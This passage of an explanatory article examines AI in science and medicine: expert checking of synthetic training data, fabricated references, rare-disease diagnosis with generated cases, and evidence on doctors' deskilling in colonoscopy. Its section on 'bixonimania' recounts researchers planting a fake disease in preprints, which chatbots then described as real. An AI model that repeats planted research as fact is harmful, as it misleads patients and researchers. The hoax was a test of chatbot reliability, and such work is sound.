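Experts could reject bad material before a model learns from it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed this approach in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In their set-up, a model generates data, a checker (a person or a better model) accepts or rejects each item, and the original model learns from what remains. In one experiment, an image generator started with only 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds with a checker, its digits were clearer than at the start, whereas without one they had degenerated badly.

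The mathematics also shows that, in the long run, the model's estimate moves to what the expert reviewers believe, even if they are wrong. Suppose that a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points, and that a model working from a few patients puts the figure at 14. The reviewers think it is 8 and reject records that look too far from that. Over many rounds, the model's estimate falls from 14 towards 8, becoming more accurate until it reaches 10 and less accurate after that. Stricter reviewing changes how fast the estimate approaches 8, but it still ends there.

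A team that looked only at the first few rounds would see steady improvement. In this theory, experts protect a model from collapse by bringing in outside information, and the model can become only as accurate as that information. For example, doctors filtering generated records in 1980 would probably have thrown out any that attributed stomach ulcers to bacteria. Test results and patients' later health are also outside information, and they don't depend on the reviewers' opinions.

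Rejecting bad records also can't restore missing ones. A radiologist might approve all 5,000 generated reports because each is sensible, even though none mentions a fracture. Someone has to compare how often fractures appear in the whole set with how often they really occur. A program could do most of that if it had reliable figures for each condition. Experts would be more useful for conditions that nobody has counted, or for writing the missing cases.

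Checking the 5,000 reports in a single training set would take one radiologist about a month of full-time work, at two minutes per report. Mixing in real reports takes very little work if the hospital has kept them. Where real data are scarce, careful checking may still be worth the effort. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked selection of generated data trained a better model than the unchecked data did, and sometimes a better one than the full human-written dataset.

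### A disease that doesn't exist

AI systems also learn from published research, and false research can easily reach them. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her colleagues invented a disease called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would repeat it. They described it in blog posts and two preprints, papers that no journal has reviewed.

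One preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), presents the disease as a darkening of the skin around the eyes, perhaps caused by blue light, and reports a trial of 50 invented people. The team left plenty of clues that the paper was fake. Mind Matters lists several, including thanks to a professor at The Starfleet Academy, funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, and a plain statement that the whole paper was made up. The name was also a clue, since "mania" is a psychiatric term and would not be used for an eye condition. A reader who knew some physics could also have noticed that the abstract gives the wavelength of the blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red.

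Within weeks, major chatbots were describing bixonimania as a real condition. Developers usually take months to train a model, so the chatbots probably found the material through web searches. If so, this wasn't model collapse, and keeping old training data would not have prevented it.

Three researchers at an Indian medical institute then cited the preprints on the disease as genuine in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted their paper, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. The site hosting the preprint by the imaginary Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) withdrew it on 10 April 2026, nearly two years after posting it and three days after a news article about the hoax.

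A specialist who read either preprint would have rejected it, and so would almost anyone else who read to the end. The hoax is therefore better evidence that people and chatbots cite papers without reading them than that only experts can spot a fake. But most false papers won't contain jokes, so a reader would need to know enough about skin or eyes to doubt the disease.

### Other false material in the literature

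Fabricated references spread in a similar way. An analysis by Nature's news team and the company Grounded AI suggests that at least tens of thousands of publications from 2025 contain invalid AI-generated references. Writers can repeat these references without using AI themselves. Sharp's *In the age of AI, we must double down on the skills* describes a common shortcut in which a researcher trusts paper A, sees that it cites paper B for some fact, and copies the reference without opening B. If an AI system invented paper B, the false reference now appears in two papers and looks more credible.

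In May 2026 the preprint server arXiv announced a one-year ban for anyone whose paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. After the ban, it will accept that person's papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted them. Sharp points out that this could also catch people who merely copied a reference. Checking that every cited paper exists wouldn't have stopped bixonimania, because the preprints did exist.

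Other papers use real data and real references but still mislead. The US government publishes the health records of thousands of people through its National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, and researchers can search them for links between any factor and any disease. An AI system can do this search and use the same template to write a separate paper about each link it finds.

Someone who tests 500 unrelated pairs of factors and diseases will find about 25 that look linked at the usual 5% level. If they publish those 25 without mentioning the other 475, each paper will look sound on its own. A model that learns from those papers may suggest drug targets based on links that arose by chance.

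Generated data can also get into the evidence for a discovery. Öz (2026), in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, describes an article by Thomas Burger, a computational biologist at Grenoble Alpes University, on ten uses of generative AI in biology. Burger considers it fairly safe to have AI choose which drugs to test, since a bad choice will fail in the laboratory. He considers it riskier to have AI fill in missing measurements or create a comparison group, because its mistakes then enter the data researchers would use to catch them.

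For instance, suppose a study of 100 patients finds a difference between two treatments that is 1.2 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. That could easily be luck. A researcher then has an AI system generate 300 more patients who follow the same pattern. Quadrupling the number of patients halves the standard error, so the same difference is now 2.4 times its standard error and passes the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance, even though the researcher has measured no new patients.

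Burger thinks a subtler problem will be more common. An AI system that cleans up real measurements may strengthen one signal or weaken another, and investigators will struggle to notice unless they understand the system deeply. Some systems give a warning. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can invent structure in parts that have no fixed shape, but it usually gives those parts low confidence scores, according to its developers. Provenance would help here too, because a reader could repeat the analysis without the generated values and see whether the effect survived.

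Saikia notes that the literature suffered from small studies, selective reporting and unpublished failures long before chatbots existed. He thinks AI may be most useful as a critic that looks for impossible numbers and duplicated images, and AI reviewers are fairly well suited to that job. But AI makes it cheaper to add bad papers as well as to find them, and journals have to pay to find them.

### When generated data help

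Generated data can also improve medical AI, especially for rare diseases, where real cases are scarce. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the best example, a model called RaDaR that was trained on 49,170 published case reports and 104,666 generated ones. RaDaR reads a patient's notes and suggests five possible diagnoses, and its answer counts as correct if the right diagnosis is among them.

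To measure what the generated cases contributed, the researchers trained a smaller model on different mixtures of real and generated cases. For diseases with no real training cases, adding generated ones raised accuracy by 7.31 percentage points. Overall accuracy was 39.08% for a model trained only on generated cases, slightly above the 37.58% for one trained only on real cases. If each model used its full set, the one trained on generated cases had about twice as many, so a generated case may still improve accuracy less than a real one.

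This worked because the generator used information that people had compiled from real patients, so it didn't have to rely on its own representation of each disease. It wrote its cases from Orphanet, a catalogue of rare diseases, and the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of signs and symptoms. The researchers also deliberately included rare conditions, which had dropped out in the experiments on collapse because models reproduced what was common. Real case reports covered only 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and with the generated cases the figure was 32.8%.

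Accuracy kept rising as they went from one generated case per disease to 30, although each doubling improved it by only about 6% of its previous value. They didn't test larger numbers, and more may not always be better. *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?* (2026) trained models on generated photographs of children's faces to recognise rare diseases. Performance improved with more pictures up to a point and then fell. When He and colleagues added 4,000 generated X-rays to 1,000 real ones, they saw no consistent benefit. Their generator had learned only from real X-rays of the same kind, so its images added little new information.

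RaDaR also helped doctors. In a randomised trial that 76 physicians completed, those with RaDaR and an internet search diagnosed 49% of the written cases correctly, compared with 28% for those with the search alone. But when the physicians with RaDaR were wrong, they were highly confident 66% of the time, compared with 27% in the other group. These figures imply that physicians made confident wrong diagnoses in about 33% of all cases with RaDaR and about 20% without it. On a ward, a confident wrong diagnosis could go into the patient's record, and a later model might learn it as fact.

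RaDaR learned from one round of generated data, so the study doesn't show what would happen if RaDaR's output were used to train a successor. The method also depends on existing descriptions of each disease. Chen and colleagues had to leave out nearly 2,000 rare diseases because the databases didn't list their signs and symptoms. Doctors will have to recognise those diseases in real patients and write down what they see before a model can generate useful cases of them.

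## Whether doctors and scientists keep the skill of judging

Doctors can describe a disease that no database covers only if they can still work out for themselves what is wrong with a patient. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports a 2026 survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

Deskilling means losing a skill because a machine now does the task. Never-skilling means not learning the skill in training because a machine always did the task. Mis-skilling means learning the machine's errors. For example, a trainee might pick up a false rule from an AI system and keep applying it when the system is off.

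### Practice, feedback and effort

Experienced doctors recognise many diseases by comparing the patient with an "illness script", a mental summary of who tends to get the disease, what goes wrong in the body and which symptoms follow. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) links all three problems to these scripts. A doctor who stops using a script may lose it. A trainee who sees the AI's diagnosis before comparing the possibilities may never form a script, which is never-skilling, and a trainee who learns from a wrong diagnosis may form a false script. Greengrass thinks never-skilling may be most likely with ambiguous cases, because AI helps people most with those.

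Trainees can also lose feedback even while they keep practising. A trainee radiologist who reads a scan alone will make mistakes, which a senior colleague will correct. If the trainee sees the AI's reading first and copies it, the senior colleague may find nothing to correct, and the trainee won't learn which findings they would have missed. People also often remember an answer better if they had to work for it.

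The loss may not show in daily work, because a doctor using AI can perform well while their own ability declines.

There is some experimental evidence for mis-skilling. *Artificial intelligence and deskilling in medicine* (Monteith, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, who gave people an invented medical task of classifying images. Some worked with an AI system that made a systematic error, and they kept making the same error after the researchers took the system away. But these people had no medical experience of the task to check the AI's advice against, and the researchers tested them soon afterwards, so the study doesn't show how long a doctor would keep making such an error.

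### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals measure a doctor's skill by the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure.

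Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial. The system switched on or off automatically depending on the date. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre while doctors got used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

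| Period | AI | Procedures | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

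But detection with the AI on was also lower than the 28.4% recorded before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about eight points. If nothing else had changed in Poland, the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%. Doctors may have become less attentive even with the AI on, or the patients or working conditions may have changed.

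Working conditions certainly changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382 over about the same length of time. Busy doctors may have inspected each bowel more quickly, but the study has no data on how long they took. The extra patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it's unclear from the study whether the later patients who had a procedure without AI were chosen purely at random.

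The fall was also uneven. The rate for the 14 male doctors dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance, while the rate for the five female doctors dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The centres that started with the highest rates also had the largest falls. A group that has done unusually well for three months will often do less well in the next three, with or without AI.

If the AI did cause the decline, three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over 28 years. A change in attention is more plausible. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across colonoscopy videos when AI was marking the videos. Someone who has learned to wait for a mark may search less thoroughly when there are no marks, but might recover the old habit fairly quickly.

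### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

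| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing access to the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary, since when the researchers measured the Polish doctors' work without AI, the doctors were still using it on other days.

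But the trial was too small to rule out a fall like the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a drop from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and the first and last phases were an average of 17 months apart, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

In Japan, a hospital put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analysed 4,712 of these patients over three years and found no decline in how often doctors detected adenomas without AI. Doctors who had detected the most adenomas before the AI arrived kept their higher rates. The hospital used both kinds of room throughout, which makes this arrangement closer to the Polish one. But the study covered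 a single hospital, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

Given these results, a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors seems less likely. A smaller loss on days without AI is still possible, and would matter most to a hospital whose AI system breaks down.

### What the reviews found

*AI in medicine* (Heudel and colleagues, 2026), a review of research up to August 2025, describes the evidence of deskilling as scarce but consistent across specialties. Of its main examples, however, only the Polish study, which the review's abstract wrongly calls a randomised trial, measured whether doctors had become worse at working alone. Two others measured automation bias, which can affect someone on their first day with a system. One is the experiment in which wrong suggestions misled 27 radiologists. In the other, more than 30% of participants in a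 pathology test abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing a wrong one from AI under time pressure.

The remaining example, from British cervical screening, didn't involve AI. Laboratories began testing samples for the human papillomavirus first, which cut the number that staff needed to examine under the microscope by 80–85%. The work moved from 45 laboratories to eight. These figures imply that each remaining laboratory examines roughly as many samples as before, which seems to have preserved the amount of practice at each site. But far fewer people get that practice, and trainees elsewhere have lost the chance to learn.

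Natali and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on deskilling and identified 17 concerns, covering skills such as physical examination, diagnosis and talking to patients. Six of the papers reported interviews, and the rest were mostly reviews, conceptual analyses and opinion pieces. None of these types of paper can show whether doctors' skill changed over time. The papers differed on whether over-reliance on AI causes deskilling or results from it.

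A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), appraised nine studies in detail. Only one, again the Polish study, measured skill after doctors had used AI, and Sánchez classes its result as a signal that needs further testing. He chose the studies himself rather than trying to include every relevant one, and the Norwegian and Japanese studies are not among them.

Nearly all of this research concerns reading images and making diagnoses. No published study seems to have tracked whether scientists who use AI get worse at judging hypotheses or analyses. The closest evidence comes from other professions. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated software (without AI) for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

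Scientists could lose the skill of recognising which results they can predict, which is different from the skill endoscopists use. The experts in the SciPredict test were good at this, presumably because they had spent years seeing their own expectations fail. A scientist who starts with the AI's prediction may form fewer expectations and so learn less from the results.

A trial could test fairly cheaply whether scientists who use AI keep the skill of judging. Researchers could ask 200 scientists to predict the results of unpublished experiments, randomly assign half to use AI at work for a year and half to work without it, and then test everyone again without AI. The tests would need to measure calibration as well as accuracy. It might be hard to find scientists willing to spend the year without AI.

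### Whether trainees have to struggle

Ron Keren, Bimal Desai and Daniel West warned about never-skilling in a May 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, subtitled "No Struggle, No Mastery". According to *No Struggle, No Doctor* (2026), a summary of the essay, they think never-skilling is a bigger danger than experienced doctors getting rusty. AI has moved on from paperwork to interpreting findings and proposing diagnoses, the tasks through which trainees learn to reason. Trainees become experts by repeatedly deciding which clues matter, listing possible diagnoses and revising the list as evidence comes in. A trainee who sees the answer first may skip these steps. Keren and his co-authors don't want to ban AI, but they argue that medical schools must deliberately change how they teach.

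The argument depends on whether trainees need to produce answers themselves or can learn as much by studying good ones. Research on learning only partly supports it. Practice at recalling and using knowledge helps people retain it, but beginners often learn more from worked examples than from struggling with problems that are too hard for them. A first-year student may therefore benefit from seeing an AI system work through a case, while a trainee two years from independent practice probably needs to work through the case personally.

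The best trial evidence for the argument comes from outside medicine. Scientific American describes a trial at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill someone needs to check AI's work. The trial covered a single task with a quiz soon afterwards, so it doesn't show what happens over years of training.

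A larger experiment, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, had nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practise mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Another group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of full answers, which largely prevented the harm. These students did 127% better in practice than those without AI, but only about as well in the exam.

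Others argue that AI can teach well. Nan Liu, who studies medical AI at Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore, told the publisher JMIR that AI can show students far more cases than any one hospital could, give instant feedback and adapt to each student's level. This could matter most for rare diseases, which a trainee might otherwise never see. In a separate *JAMA* essay, Graham McMahon, who heads ACCME, the American body that accredits doctors' continuing education, describes how AI could help doctors learn as they work by giving them guidance about a particular patient when they need it. ACCME's *When the Algorithm Teaches* (2026) reports that he also warns of an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which a fluent explanation makes people think they understand more than they do.

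The best medical trial suggesting that AI can help people build skill is probably from 2022, when Ali Fazlollahi and colleagues at McGill University had 70 medical students practise removing a brain tumour in a simulator. Students who received feedback from an AI tutor improved more than those taught remotely by an expert. The tutor compared their movements with those of skilled surgeons, but the students still did the operation themselves. A simulator can measure hand movements exactly, but nobody can measure as directly whether a student is judging a drug target sensibly.

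Doctors have learned less from AI that helps with the task itself. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but after adjusting for differences between doctors and patients, most of the gain had gone by the last phase. Sketchy, which sells teaching software to medical schools, reports a 2026 randomised trial by Teng and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations nearly halved medical students' diagnostic accuracy on written cases. Correct explanations did not measurably improve accuracy compared with working without AI.

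These trials suggest that AI which gives answers is riskier for trainees than AI which asks questions or corrects their attempts. *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* (Monnerat) draws the same distinction in summarizing a 2026 *Nature Medicine* article, but cautions that direct evidence of never-skilling in medical trainees is still lacking. Some of the studies that do follow students over time, including one discussed in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026), rely on the students' own accounts. This is a weakness because students who mistake a fluent explanation for understanding can't accurately report how much they have learned.

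### Safeguards and how far anyone has tested them

Mori told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. Proposed solutions fall into four groups, and researchers have tested some of them for other purposes.

**Answering before seeing the AI's answer.** AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?*, from the American medical schools' association, quotes several teachers who recommend forming your own answer before seeing the AI's. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes the DEFT-AI teaching method, in which a supervisor discusses the trainee's diagnosis and evidence, gives feedback and recommends how to use AI. Agudo's and Everett's experiments tested how judging first affects accuracy, but not whether it preserves skill. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people relied less on wrong AI advice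 when the software made them think first, for instance by asking for their own decision. They also tended to dislike the versions that helped most, so busy doctors might try to bypass them.

**Periods without AI.** One safeguard is to work without AI some of the time, as when teachers have students solve problems with their laptops closed. The Polish study tested this by accident, because the doctors did 47% of their later procedures without AI. If AI did reduce their skill or attention, working without it nearly half the time was not enough to prevent that. The Japanese doctors also worked partly without AI and kept their detection rates, so the evidence is mixed. Practice without AI may work better if doctors also get feedback on what they missed.

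**Regular checks of competence.** Airline pilots must pass simulator tests every six months. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that medical AI tools could periodically test or coach their users. BMJ Group's *Overreliance on AI risks eroding new and future doctors’ critical thinking* describes a proposal for supervised exams that exclude AI. Greengrass proposes regular assessments with the AI off, but hasn't yet tested them. He warns that doctors may hide their doubts if a hospital can use records of their reasoning to judge them, so he wants to keep records for learning separate from those used for assessment.

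Ordinary patient results are a poor way to do these checks. By the formula for trial sizes, a hospital would need about 800 procedures before the AI arrived and 800 after to detect a fall in one doctor's detection rate from 28% to 22%. The Polish doctors averaged about 73 procedures each in the three months after the AI arrived, so collecting 800 would take nearly three years. Testing doctors on recordings that each contain a known growth would be much more efficient. With 60 recordings before and 60 after, a hospital would probably detect a fall from 90% to 70%. British breast-screening staff already assess themselves on sets of mammograms with known answers.

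BMJ Group's article also proposes teaching cases that mix correct and flawed AI answers. Trainees would accept, amend or reject each answer and justify the decision from primary sources. Airport screeners are tested in a similar way during real work. Software occasionally adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. The same method could directly measure the share of AI errors that a medical reviewer corrects. If a reviewer catches 70 of 100 inserted errors, the true share is probably between about 60% and 80%.

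A hospital would have to reveal each inserted error before anyone acted on it. Too many errors might make doctors suspicious of correct advice, so the hospital should also count how many right answers they change to wrong ones. Inserting errors would be safer in drug research, where a company could add old, failed candidates to a list and see whether its scientists rejected them. But the company would need to disguise any candidate the scientists might recognise.

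### What a reserve of judges would cost

In hospitals, practice without AI would mean worse care for some patients. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. The share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that introduced AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a difference in change of about 4.9 percentage points. If doctors did one colonoscopy in ten without AI, about five in every 1,000 patients overall would leave with no adenoma found when AI would have helped the doctor find one. Many of these growths would never become cancer, but some might.

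Hospitals could avoid most of that harm by having the doctor look first without AI and then again with it. The experienced Norwegian doctors took about nine minutes to inspect the bowel. Repeating the inspection in one procedure out of ten would add 15 hours per 1,000 colonoscopies, as well as some discomfort for the patients. For scans, a radiologist can write down a reading before opening the AI's. This takes extra time, but the patient still gets the benefit of the AI.

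For research, suppose a field such as liver disease kept 200 specialists who spent a tenth of their time judging candidates without AI. Each would have about 180 hours a year for this, enough to judge 360 candidates at half an hour each. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, that tenth of their time would cost $6 million a year in total. The field would also have to train replacements. If careers last 30 years and training takes five, about 33 people would be in training at any time, at a cost of perhaps $5 million a year.

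The $11 million total is roughly half the cost of one inexpensive phase 3 trial. Fifty such groups would cost about $550 million a year, a little over 1% of the US National Institutes of Health budget. These figures exclude the laboratory tests that would give the judges feedback, although many judges could learn from the same results. They are also based on 200 people being enough, which nobody has studied.

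Drug companies and hospitals may be unwilling to pay for the reserve even if they can afford it. Every drug company benefits if good judges exist, but each can save money by letting others train them. Hospitals have a similar incentive to use AI for routine work and hire specialists trained elsewhere. The government could pay through Medicare, which already funds much of the training of American doctors and could require practice without AI as a condition of that funding. It could also charge the companies that benefit. Drug companies already pay the FDA more than $4 million to review a typical application for a new drug, and a similar fee could pay for independent judges and their training.
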